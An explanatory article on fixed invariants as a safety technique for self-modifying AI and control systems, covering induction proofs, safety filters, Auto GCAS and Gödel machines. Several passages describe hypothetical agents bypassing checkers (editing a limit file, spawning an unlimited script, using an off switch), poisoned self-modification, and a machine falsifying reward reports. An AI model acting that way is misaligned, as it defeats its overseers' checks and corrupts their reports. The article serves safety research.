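# Fixed invariants as a safety technique for self-modifying systems

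## What an invariant is and how it could hold through self-modification

A self-modifying system is a computer system that can change the code, weights, goals or rules that determine its later behaviour. An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that the designers intend to stay true after every permitted change. Fixed invariants are one proposal for keeping such systems safe. The designers choose a property that rules out unacceptable behaviour and permit only changes that preserve it. If the scheme works, the system can rewrite itself many times without leaving its safe region, the set of versions that the designers regard as acceptable.

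The idea comes from program verification, where computer scientists have long used invariants to prove properties of programs that do not rewrite themselves. Control engineers, logicians and builders of AI agents have since tried to apply it to self-modifying systems.

### Self-modification and drift

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a present-day AI agent into two parts: a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its numerical weights, and a scaffold of prompts, stored memories, tools and control code around it. The agent modifies itself when its own activity produces a lasting change to either part, so working notes that vanish at the end of a task do not count. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems including coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit the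 program they run on, and self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades.

Each version starts from the one before, so small losses can add up. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, count "generational accumulation" among seven effects that amplify security threats to such agents. For example, a system that lost 1% of its compliance with safety rules per generation would lose about 40% over 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Measured drift can look different. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents that store and reuse their experience, testing them every 20 steps in a household environment. Safety worsened sharply at first and then levelled off without recovering in any of the models, though runs of more than 800 steps showed further decline.

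A falling curve does not by itself show that self-modification caused the decline. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that revise their own controller files, memory and skills, criticizes earlier work for not distinguishing failures caused by particular changes from those due to chance. Gong and colleagues propose comparing the self-modifying system with a matched copy whose updates are frozen.

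A bad change can also outlast its cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task agent and its own improvement procedure. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a web server's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A fixed invariant is meant to block such a change when the system tries to adopt it.

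### The induction argument

Suppose a company lets a software agent buy office supplies and rewrite its own program to get better at comparing suppliers. Every version of the program must follow the rule that no order can exceed $100. A separate program, the checker, reads each proposed rewrite and either installs or rejects it.

The case for trusting this arrangement is a proof by induction. Write V₀ for the first version of the agent, Vₙ for the version after n changes, and I(V) for the statement that version V satisfies the invariant. The proof needs four premises:

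1. Start: I(V₀) is true.
2. Step: if I(Vₙ) is true and the checker accepts the change from Vₙ to Vₙ₊₁, then I(Vₙ₊₁) is true.
3. Coverage: no change takes effect unless the checker accepts it.
4. Safety: if I(V) is true, then V lies in the safe region.

The start premise gives I(V₀). The step and coverage premises together give I(V₁), then I(V₂), and so on for every n, and the safety premise then implies that each version is safe. The proof works for any number of changes, which is why an invariant looks like an answer to drift. If each generation kept only 99% of a property, the losses would compound, but an invariant is kept in full at every change.

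Three conditions are enough for ordinary program verification. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) writes them as Σ₀ ⊆ I, post(I) ⊆ I and I ⊆ P. The starting states Σ₀ are in the set I, any step from a state in I leads to a state in I, and every state in I belongs to the set P of safe states. Coverage is not a separate condition there because a "step" means anything the program can do. A self-modifying system needs coverage as a separate premise because the checker examines only the changes that reach it, and the system may change in other ways.

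The step premise is the hardest part to establish. Soni (2026) phrases it as a question in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*: "does every new capability preserve the safety of the last?" For the purchasing agent, the rule "no order above $100" is too weak on its own to prove the premise. A version may obey it only because its catalogue contains just pens and paper. A rewrite that adds furniture then breaks the rule without changing the ordering code.

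The company therefore needs a stronger invariant. Suppose every purchase must pass through one function, which rejects any total above 100, and only that function has the key to the payment account. The checker accepts a rewrite if it leaves the function unchanged and gives no other part of the program access to the key. The inductive step now holds, because if Vₙ can pay only through this function and the rewrite meets both conditions, then Vₙ₊₁ can pay only through it too. The programmers confirm the property for V₀ by reading its code, and it follows for every later version. However, the checker also rejects some harmless rewrites, such as one that only makes the function faster.

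This kind of strengthening is routine in verification. Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, illustrate it with a dealer and two players who pass tokens. The three can never all hold a token at once, but that fact alone is not enough to prove that every move preserves it. The induction needs a more detailed property that implies it. There is no general method for finding such a property. According to *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, in most interesting settings no algorithm can determine for every system whether a suitable invariant exists.

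The argument has worked for real self-modifying code. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), Myreen proved the correctness of a compiler that translates a program into machine code while the program runs. In one version, the generated code calls the code generator, which may then alter the code that called it. Myreen's invariant required that the machine code in memory match the source program, that the code generator still be present, and that a record of what it had translated so far be kept up to date. A theorem prover checked that every step preserves the invariant. However, the source language had only eight instructions, and Myreen knew beforehand every kind of edit the compiler could make, which the designers of an agent that invents its own rewrites would not know.

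### Text, behaviour and effects

The invariant "no order above $100" can apply to the agent's text, its behaviour or its effects in the world. Applied to text, it requires that certain lines of code stay in place, which a checker can confirm by comparing files character by character. Applied to behaviour, it requires that the program submit no order above $100 on any input. Applied to effects, it requires that the company never pay more than $100 for an order.

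An invariant can hold for an agent's code, its behaviour or its effects without holding for the others. The lines that guard payments can stay unchanged while a new routine pays without running them. A programmer can translate the whole agent into another programming language, replacing all of its code without changing its behaviour. And an agent that submits an order for $98 may cost the company $196 if the supplier charges the card twice.

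*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) formalizes the first of these distinctions. Each version of the system has an index, which stands for its program text, and a function, which is what the program computes. Each step of self-modification turns one index into another. The system counts as static once its function stops changing, even if its index keeps changing forever.

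Behaviour is closer than text to what the company cares about, but it is harder to check. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given nontrivial behavioural property. A checker can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts a change that breaks the invariant, but then it has to refuse some harmless changes. The purchasing checker takes this approach, using conditions on text (an untouched function and a private key) to guarantee a fact about behaviour. Effects are even harder to check, because reading the program does not reveal what a supplier's billing system does. A guarantee about effects therefore always depends on assumptions about the world outside the program.

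### Four ways the argument fails

The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so if any version is unsafe, a premise or an assumption behind one must be false. The start premise can be false, but it concerns a single program that has not yet changed, so ordinary testing and proof can deal with it. The other failures are specific to self-modification.

An invariant is misspecified if satisfying it does not ensure safety. The purchasing agent can spend $4,950 in an afternoon by placing fifty orders of $99, even though every version satisfies the invariant and the checker has made no mistake. A monthly cap would close this gap but leave others, such as a $90 subscription that nobody can cancel for ten years. Self-improvement may steer the agent toward such gaps. If the company keeps whichever rewrites complete the most purchases, splitting large orders counts as an improvement. Pu and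 colleagues cite an experiment that used an approximate score to pick the best of up to 32 answers to science questions. As the selection grew stronger, true accuracy rose and then fell. Gong and colleagues give the example of PowerPlay, a system that takes on new problems while preserving its solutions to old ones. PowerPlay has an invariant, but preserving old skills does not amount to preserving safety constraints.

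The step premise fails when the checker accepts a change that breaks the invariant (a false acceptance). Suppose the company gets tired of its checker refusing so many rewrites and replaces it with one that runs each rewrite on a thousand sample orders. One rewrite adds the express delivery charge after the comparison with $100, so a $95 order goes out at $115. The rewrite passes because none of the sample orders uses express delivery.

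Changes that are harmless individually can also do damage together, a problem that Gong and colleagues list as open. If the agent compares the total with 100 twice, once when it fills in the order form and once when it pays, a rewrite that drops either comparison as redundant is harmless by itself. But a checker that tests both rewrites against the same old version will approve both, and installing both removes the limit. The induction therefore requires checking each rewrite against the version in place when that rewrite is installed.

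How much a rare false acceptance matters depends on whether the designers need a guarantee or only a low violation rate. *SAHOO*, a 2026 framework for holding constraints through cycles of self-improvement, covered 189 tasks in code, mathematics and truthfulness. It preserved its constraints in code and mathematics and kept violations low in truthfulness. A low violation rate may be good engineering, but it does not establish the step premise, because a single violating version removes the guarantee for all its descendants.

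A change may also never reach the checker. The coverage premise is then false, and the failure is a bypassed check. For example, the checker might read the limit from a settings file that the agent can edit, and the agent might change 100 to 1,000. Or the agent might write a separate script with no limit and give it a card number to make purchases. The script is a successor that acts in the agent's place, so it can order above $100 even though no version of the agent itself ever does.

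*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats the rule for accepting self-edits as another component the agent may be able to edit. Pu and colleagues provide some experimental evidence of what can happen when an evaluator loses its fixed reference points. In their system, the evaluator and the skills it graded evolved together. After the reference points were removed, one measure passed nearly every report, while a separate skill score went up.

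The last failure occurs when an assumption behind the invariant stops being true, even without a faulty change or any evasion. The guarded function compares a number with 100, which worked while every supplier billed in dollars. When a supplier switches to pounds, an order for 100 comes to well over $100, though the code hasn't changed. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) warns that a formalization may not match reality closely enough, and cites the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where software verification produced invalid guarantees. The rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, and the engineers had relied on a range of horizontal speeds that Ariane 4 never exceeded but Ariane 5 did.

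A self-modifying system's own accepted changes can make an assumption false. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that after an accepted update, a robot may enter states or issue commands that its existing monitors were never designed for. The purchasing agent might learn to sign annual supply contracts, which the company did not consider when it wrote a rule about orders.

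When an assumption behind the invariant no longer holds, someone must be able to replace the rule, but any way of changing it could also let a harmful change avoid the check. Bukatin also argues that invariants for open-ended systems cannot be written once and kept. The system and everyone with a stake in it would have to keep refining them, and that process would need its own invariants, including fairness. This is a serious objection to fixed invariants for very general systems, but a much weaker one for a purchasing agent, whose owner can rewrite the rule by hand once a year.

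### A thin literature

Little research addresses invariants of self-modifying systems as such. Bukatin looked for it in 2024 and found only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agents that reason about their successors, and a lightly cited 1995 paper by Yuan Chongyi on self-modifying nets, which extend a standard mathematical model of concurrent processes. Bukatin had also asked about it on the forum LessWrong, under the name mishka. The one person who replied agreed that there was not much, and thought the obvious reason was that real agents are complicated and hard to reason about. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) is one of the few later works to make preserving "critical invariants" an explicit aim.

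Work on self-improving AI surged in 2026, but it has changed this less than one might expect. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that revise and then reuse their own improvement procedures focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive. Gong and colleagues still consider it an open question which safety properties can serve as invariants across long and mixed sequences of updates, and under what assumptions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that the field lacks clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

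## A safety filter around a learning controller

Fixed invariants have their best record in control engineering, where they keep machines such as robots and aircraft safe. The controller, which is the program or person that steers the machine, may learn, change or make mistakes. Engineers allow this and place a fixed filter between the controller and the motors. The filter replaces any command that would take the machine out of a safe set of physical states and passes on the rest. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof of safety does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes.

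The induction argument runs over moments in time instead of versions of a program. The invariant concerns the state of the machine, and the filter must preserve it from one moment to the next whatever command arrives. If the filter can do that for every command, it can do it for every controller, so nobody needs to examine the controller's rewrites as the checker had to in the purchasing example.

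### Staying inside a set

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that describe it at a given moment, such as its position and speed. A set of states is forward-invariant if a machine that starts in the set stays in it at all later times.

The states that currently break no rule do not usually form such a set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. Suppose a cart can brake at 1 m/s². Stopping from a speed of v takes v²/2 metres, so at 8 metres from the wall its highest safe speed is 4 m/s. Like "no order above $100", "the cart has not hit the wall" is too weak to guarantee that it will stay true. Adding the speed limit makes it strong enough. A cart with worse brakes has a lower speed limit at any given distance, and therefore a smaller safe set.

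Engineers often describe the safe set with a function h of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. It measures how much margin is left. A filter could wait until h reaches zero and then block any command that would reduce it further. In theory this is enough, by a result known as Nagumo's theorem. In practice the edge has no thickness, and a filter that acts only there acts too late. The usual condition therefore applies throughout the set:

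dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant.

The margin h may shrink no faster than α times its current value. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 6 metres may shrink at up to 6 m/s and a margin of 0.1 metres at up to 0.1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all. This condition keeps the state safe because the rate of change of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. So e^(αt)·h never falls, and h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). A machine that starts with a positive margin can therefore keep approaching the edge but never cross it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general version, in which any suitably smooth increasing function that passes through zero can replace multiplication by α.

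The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the machine has an available command that satisfies the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the standard filter built on such a function, which chooses the command closest to the controller's own among those that satisfy the condition. If the controller's command already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

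### A cart and an unexpected push

The simplest example is a cart on a track whose controller sets its speed directly, so that dx/dt = u, where x is the position in metres and u is the commanded speed. The safe set is x ≤ 10, which gives h = 10 − x. Since dh/dt = −u, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ α(10 − x).

The filter outputs the smaller of the controller's command and α(10 − x). Suppose α = 1 and a badly trained controller always commands 5 m/s towards the end of the track. Starting from x = 0, the cart reaches 5 after one second. From there the filter caps its speed at 10 − x, so the cart is at about 8.2 after two seconds and 9.75 after four, and it never reaches 10. The filter always lets through commands to back away. A learning algorithm could replace the controller at any point in the run and the cart would still stay within the limit.

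Now add a steady wind that the engineers left out of their model. It pushes the cart forward at a speed of d, so the true equation is dx/dt = u + d. If the controller keeps commanding full speed, the filter outputs α(10 − x), and the cart comes to rest where α(10 − x) + d = 0. That is at

x = 10 + d/α.

For α = 1 and d = 0.5, the cart settles at 10.5, half a metre outside the safe set. There the filter correctly applies its formula and permits only commands of −0.5 or lower, and a command of −0.5 exactly cancels the wind. The formula is wrong because it treats the commanded speed as the true speed.

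Raising α to 5 would reduce the overshoot to 0.1 metres, but the cart would keep its speed until much nearer the edge and have to slow down more sharply. If the engineers know that the push never exceeds some value D, they can subtract D from the limit and allow only u ≤ α(10 − x) − D. With α = 1 and D = 0.5, the cart stops at 10 in the strongest expected wind and at 9.5 on a calm day, when it loses half a metre of usable track. A push of 0.8 exceeds D and would still carry the cart to 10.3.

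More complicated machines behave in much the same way. Xu and colleagues show that under a small but persistent disturbance, the filter holds the state near a larger set than the intended one, and that this set grows with the disturbance. Filters designed to handle disturbances need a limit on how large the disturbances can be. For example, the industrial filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) is guaranteed to respect its constraints as long as disturbances stay within assumed bounds. Engineers have to measure or estimate those bounds, because no proof can supply them.

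A system can also stay in the safe set without completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that would reach their target from any starting point without a filter. Adding one can make the machine stop somewhere else, circle endlessly or move away without limit. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar and never reach the goal.

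### Switching to a backup

For a complicated machine, finding a formula for h can be very hard. The Simplex architecture avoids the need for one. It combines an untrusted main controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Before passing on a command, a monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise the switch hands control to the backup.

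The invariant is that the backup can still rescue the machine. It holds at the start. The monitor only passes commands that preserve it. Running the backup also preserves it, because a machine partway along a rescue path can continue along that path.

In some versions, the monitor simulates the backup controller each time instead of looking up a precomputed safe set. It runs the simulation until the machine reaches a state where it can remain safely, such as a car at a standstill or an aeroplane flying in circles. This is much easier than working out the whole set in advance, though prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the path. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require a trusted backup. An unverified program, perhaps a neural network, proposes backup paths, and the monitor checks each one. If a new path fails the check, the machine uses the last one that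 passed.

The main controller can keep learning with the switch in place. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes the Neural Simplex Architecture (2020), which takes control away from a neural network when it issues a potentially unsafe command. The system then retrains the network while the machine keeps running and later returns control to it. Its developers applied the architecture to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

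Reinforcement learning systems especially need a filter because they learn by trial and error and will try dangerous actions too. Designers can deduct points for dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues note that these penalties are difficult to weigh against the task and do not guarantee safety once the system is in use. A shield instead corrects an unsafe action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for building shields automatically. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, a rule might state that a robot must never drive into a stairwell. An algorithm combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment to produce the shield, which needs no information about the learner's internal workings.

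In the experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A shield can also hide a learner's mistakes from training. If the training data contain only the corrected actions, the system may never learn to avoid the actions it originally chose, so it should record both the original and corrected actions.

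### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex filter that has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. The main controller is a human pilot. As with a self-modifying program, engineers cannot verify in advance what the pilot will do.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g at the last moment. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

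Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop a system that automatically avoids these crashes, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's older product page gives the same numbers, so the count may be out of date.

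Counting saves also takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. Still, the record has been good enough that others are adopting the system. Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

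The invariant only keeps a jet clear of the ground. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which a separate system would address. When AFRL described that system, the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

Even for ground collisions, the pilot can override Auto GCAS or turn it off. Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". The filter stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it depends on has failed. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off for good. To avoid unnecessary pull-ups, engineers had pilots dive towards the ground in a 1995 study and pull up when they felt they had to. They then timed the system to step in later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds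 to spare.

An off switch is reasonable for pilots, who have every reason to want the protection. A learning controller could use it to bypass the check, and training could favour doing so if it raised the controller's score. This matters for aircraft too. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports on tests of jets that AI agents can fly.

### What a self-improving robot can change

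Hobbs and colleagues claim that a new controller needs no new safety proof, while *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* argues that a safeguard holds only for the setup on which engineers validated it. These claims seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of change. The proof for the cart covers every possible command, so a new way of choosing commands cannot affect it. But the proof also assumes that the equation of motion is right, the position reading is correct, the cart can always carry out a safe command, and every command passes through an intact filter. A self-improving robot may also revise its sensing, motor interface and recovery routines, and practice wears out its hardware, any of which could make these assumptions false.

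A safety filter relies on a known model of how the machine responds to commands. An F-16 responds to its controls in the same way whatever its pilot learns, but a robot's response can change when someone replaces its gripper or updates its software. Many learned controllers output scaled numbers, which the software converts into physical movements using statistics from the training data. Work on a method called FAN showed that updating those statistics shifts the scale. Suppose an output of 1 means 2 m/s and the filter caps the output at 0.5, or 1 m/s. If an output of 1 means 4 m/s after retraining on faster movements, the same cap lets the robot move at 2 m/s. Engineers can avoid this error by placing the filter after the conversion, where it handles physical units.

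Letting the filter use the robot's own learned model of the world would be riskier. In PlayWorld, a system that trains robots inside such a model, long training kept raising the predicted reward while success on real hardware fell, because the controller had adapted to small errors in the model. A controller trained against a filter's model might adapt to that model's errors in the same way.

A safety filter needs an accurate measurement of the system's state. If the cart's sensor reads half a metre short, the cart stops at 10.5 metres instead of 10, even without any wind. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, and it leaves the pilot in charge if its supporting equipment fails. Robots often have to judge things that are harder to measure, such as whether a grip is secure, and a self-improving robot may write its own detector. In a simulated experiment called SEAR, one run saved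 a program for recognizing success. The program later passed 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs without the faulty program. The program judged success rather than safety, but a safety monitor written by the robot could fail in the same way. If it did, it would also label dangerous attempts as good examples for the next round of training.

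Auto GCAS has one well-tested backup manoeuvre and does not attempt it when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Other filters can reach a state where no command is acceptable. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that this can happen when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors. They derive tests that can certify, for some systems, a region where an acceptable command always exists.

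Wear can invalidate such a certificate. If the cart's brakes weaken from 1 m/s² to 0.5, stopping from 4 m/s takes 16 metres instead of 8. A filter that still allows 4 m/s at a distance of 8 metres will let the cart hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Revised software can also remove a backup, for example if a new reset routine leaves an object where the gripper cannot reach it. Going back to the old software will not repair the brakes or an object the robot has crushed.

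A robot can learn a backup policy when no proven one exists. Recovery RL estimates the chance of breaking a constraint and switches to a learned recovery policy when that chance gets too high. The method, tested in simulation and on a surgical robot, extends filtering to tasks too complicated for a proof, but it reduces risk without guaranteeing safety.

The ENPIRE system lets coding agents rewrite a robot's training software based on the robot's experiments. The agents can use the system's safety, reset and verification services, which come from an earlier stage under human guidance, but cannot modify them. Some software agents have similar fixed cores.

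Locking the filter protects its code, but the filter can still become inaccurate. If the robot gets a new gripper, a locked filter will keep using the model of the old one until somebody outside the learning loop updates it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore recommends recording which component versions each safety check covered, and marking the check as out of date when any of them changes. Engineers would then repeat only the affected checks, but nobody has yet tested the approach over several generations of a robot that revises how it learns.

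## The Gödel machine: no rewrite without a proof

A safety filter works because engineers prevent the controller from changing it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) instead proposed a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The mac​hine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas can refer to themselves. Schmidhuber wanted an optimal problem solver more than a safe one, but the design matters for safety because the machine relies on proof alone and never adopts a rewrite just because it did well in tests.

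### How the machine works

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the useful work, such as ordering office supplies, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for improvements to both programs. It reasons from axioms, statements that a proof may take for granted, which the designers write into the initial software:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory from one step to the next.
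- Environment axioms state what the designers know about the outside world, for example that inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, including the machine's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal, and related axioms set the value of each reward and the cost of each action.

The designers add the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. The program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, using the same technique that lets a program print its own text.

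A utility function gives each situation a number, which the machine tries to make as high as possible. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, t is the current step and T is the last step. The function also accounts for the rewards the machine could have earned in the time it spends searching for proofs.

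The searcher tries small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so they cannot produce an invalid proof. Another instruction adds current observations of the machine's memory to the proof as theorems, so a proof can use the machine's experience as evidence.

The search favours short programs. If every extra bit of length halves a program's share of the search time, a 40-bit program gets about one trillionth of it. If that program needs one second to write a proof, the searcher might take about 35,000 years to find the proof. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as the best proof-writing program up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The hope is that the machine will find, early on, a short proof that a faster searcher would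 be useful, and will then install that searcher.

Along with each proof, the searcher prepares a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. A bit called switchbit starts at 0, and only an instruction called check() can change it. If the last line of the current proof has the required form, check() sets switchbit to 1 and transfers control to switchprog. Switchprog can then overwrite everything in memory except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the latest input.

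### The target theorem

The line that check() looks for is the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, running switchprog at time t₁ has higher utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes a moment, and the comparison has to be true when the switch happens.

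The right-hand side covers everything the unmodified machine might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 1.5 units but delete the proof searcher. If kept, the searcher would in ten hours find rewrite B, which would raise the reward to 3 units an hour. Switching to A yields 1,500 units, while waiting for B yields 10 + 990 × 3 = 2,980. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

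If A instead keeps the searcher running at full speed, switching yields 15 + 2,970 = 2,985 units, so the target theorem is true. The machine can prove it without knowing anything about B, because it only has to show that the new version earns more in the meantime and will find whatever the old version would have found, just as soon.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalizes this to any utility function that the designers can write down formally, provided the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving its target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

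The proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, which are to switch or to keep searching. The second option includes every switchprog that the searcher might produce later. If one of those were worth waiting for, continuing to search would have at least as much utility as switching, so the target theorem would be false and the searcher could not have proved it.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with the others that this searcher would find from these axioms in the time remaining, so the machine may well miss a brilliant one. Schmidhuber restates the claim more plainly in *The New AI*, as a proof that none of the alternatives is worth waiting for.

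The paper also gives a relaxed target theorem that replaces > with ≥, which lets the machine adopt any change that provably does not make things worse. This is closer to what a safety engineer would ask for.

### What stays fixed

The purchasing agent could not modify its checker or its payment function. A Gödel machine can modify all of its software, so its fixed core consists of the hardware and the few variables the hardware reserves. It can change how it divides time between solver and searcher, and it can replace its axioms with theorems derived from them. It can even change its utility function and the form of the target theorem, as long as the new ones are provably better according to the old ones.

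The rule for accepting rewrites preserves the utility function. Suppose a rewrite would replace the purchasing agent's goal of saving money with the easier goal of sending as many emails as possible. The machine evaluates the rewrite using its present utility function, under which a future spent sending emails is bad. The target theorem is therefore false, and the rewrite is rejected. Schmidhuber gives the same answer to readers who ask whether the machine could adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards.

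The first rewrite could replace the proof searcher. The target theorem seems to cover only that rewrite, and readers have asked Schmidhuber what prevents later ones from being destructive. Schmidhuber answers that the utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of every later rewrite it makes possible, so the machine must take all of those effects into account when it proves that the first rewrite is useful.

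This is a valid answer given the theorem's assumptions, but it makes the proof much harder to find. In the induction argument for the purchasing agent, each approval covered one change and the checker would examine the next, whereas here one proof has to cover the machine's whole future. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old version has to reason about proofs that nobody has written yet, and Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove that whatever it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that a badly specified machine may approve obviously bad rewrites or be unable to approve obviously good ones.

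Later work has not always left as much of the system open to change as Schmidhuber did. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) carries the optimality guarantee over to a new framework for self-improving programs, but supplies the axioms and the utility function from outside as read-only data.

### False axioms and flawed goals

Anything follows from a contradiction. If the axioms describing the machine's hardware, code and world contain even one, the machine could prove the target theorem for every switchprog, including one that erases its memory.

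Consistency is also too weak an assumption. The proof of the Global Optimality Theorem infers that a statement is true because the searcher proved it, but consistent axioms can still have false consequences. If an axiom implies that every supplier bills in dollars and one supplier later switches to pounds, the machine may produce a valid proof that a costly rewrite saves money, and the checker would follow its rules in accepting it.

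Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would treat its theorems as true only with some probability. This avoids some contradictions, because a prediction with a probability below 1 is not contradicted by a different outcome. But it also means giving up certainty. If each target theorem had an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that a thousand of them were all true would be about 37%.

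Even perfect axioms do not help if the goal is wrong. Suppose the company defines utility as the list price minus the price paid, added up over all orders. The agent then gains by buying discounted goods that nobody needs. A rewrite that limits it to items staff have asked for would lower its utility, so the machine would reject the repair. The rule protects the utility function from change even when the function is bad. Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, makes this objection with Steunebrink and Thórisson in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They are sceptical about the safety of proof-based self-modification because a system might perfectly optimize itself towards a flawed utility function, and they doubt that human designers have the wisdom to write a flawless one.

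The machine may also be able to increase its reward by manipulating the source. In the standard utility function, rewards arrive through a reserved input that the machine's software cannot write to directly, but the software can act on whatever sends them. If the purchasing agent's rewards come from the accounting department's savings reports, and the axioms imply that falsified reports would raise the total reward, the machine may be able to prove that falsifying them is the best plan. Schmidhuber's answer about bogus utility functions does not cover this case, because the utility function never changes.

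The machine also preserves nothing except utility. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from pressing the same lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. That is correct by the machine's own standard, since searching for proofs takes time away from pressing the lever. But nothing will then check later changes if the lever stops working. Likewise, the machine would keep a spending limit, an activity log or an off switch only if its utility function made it worth keeping.

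An expected total also allows gambles. A rewrite with a 99% chance of gaining 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 500 has an expected gain of 4.9, so the machine would accept it if it could prove those odds and had no better option to wait for. Designers who care about the 1% can choose a utility function based on the worst case, which Schmidhuber's framework allows, but the machine would then be able to prove fewer rewrites useful.

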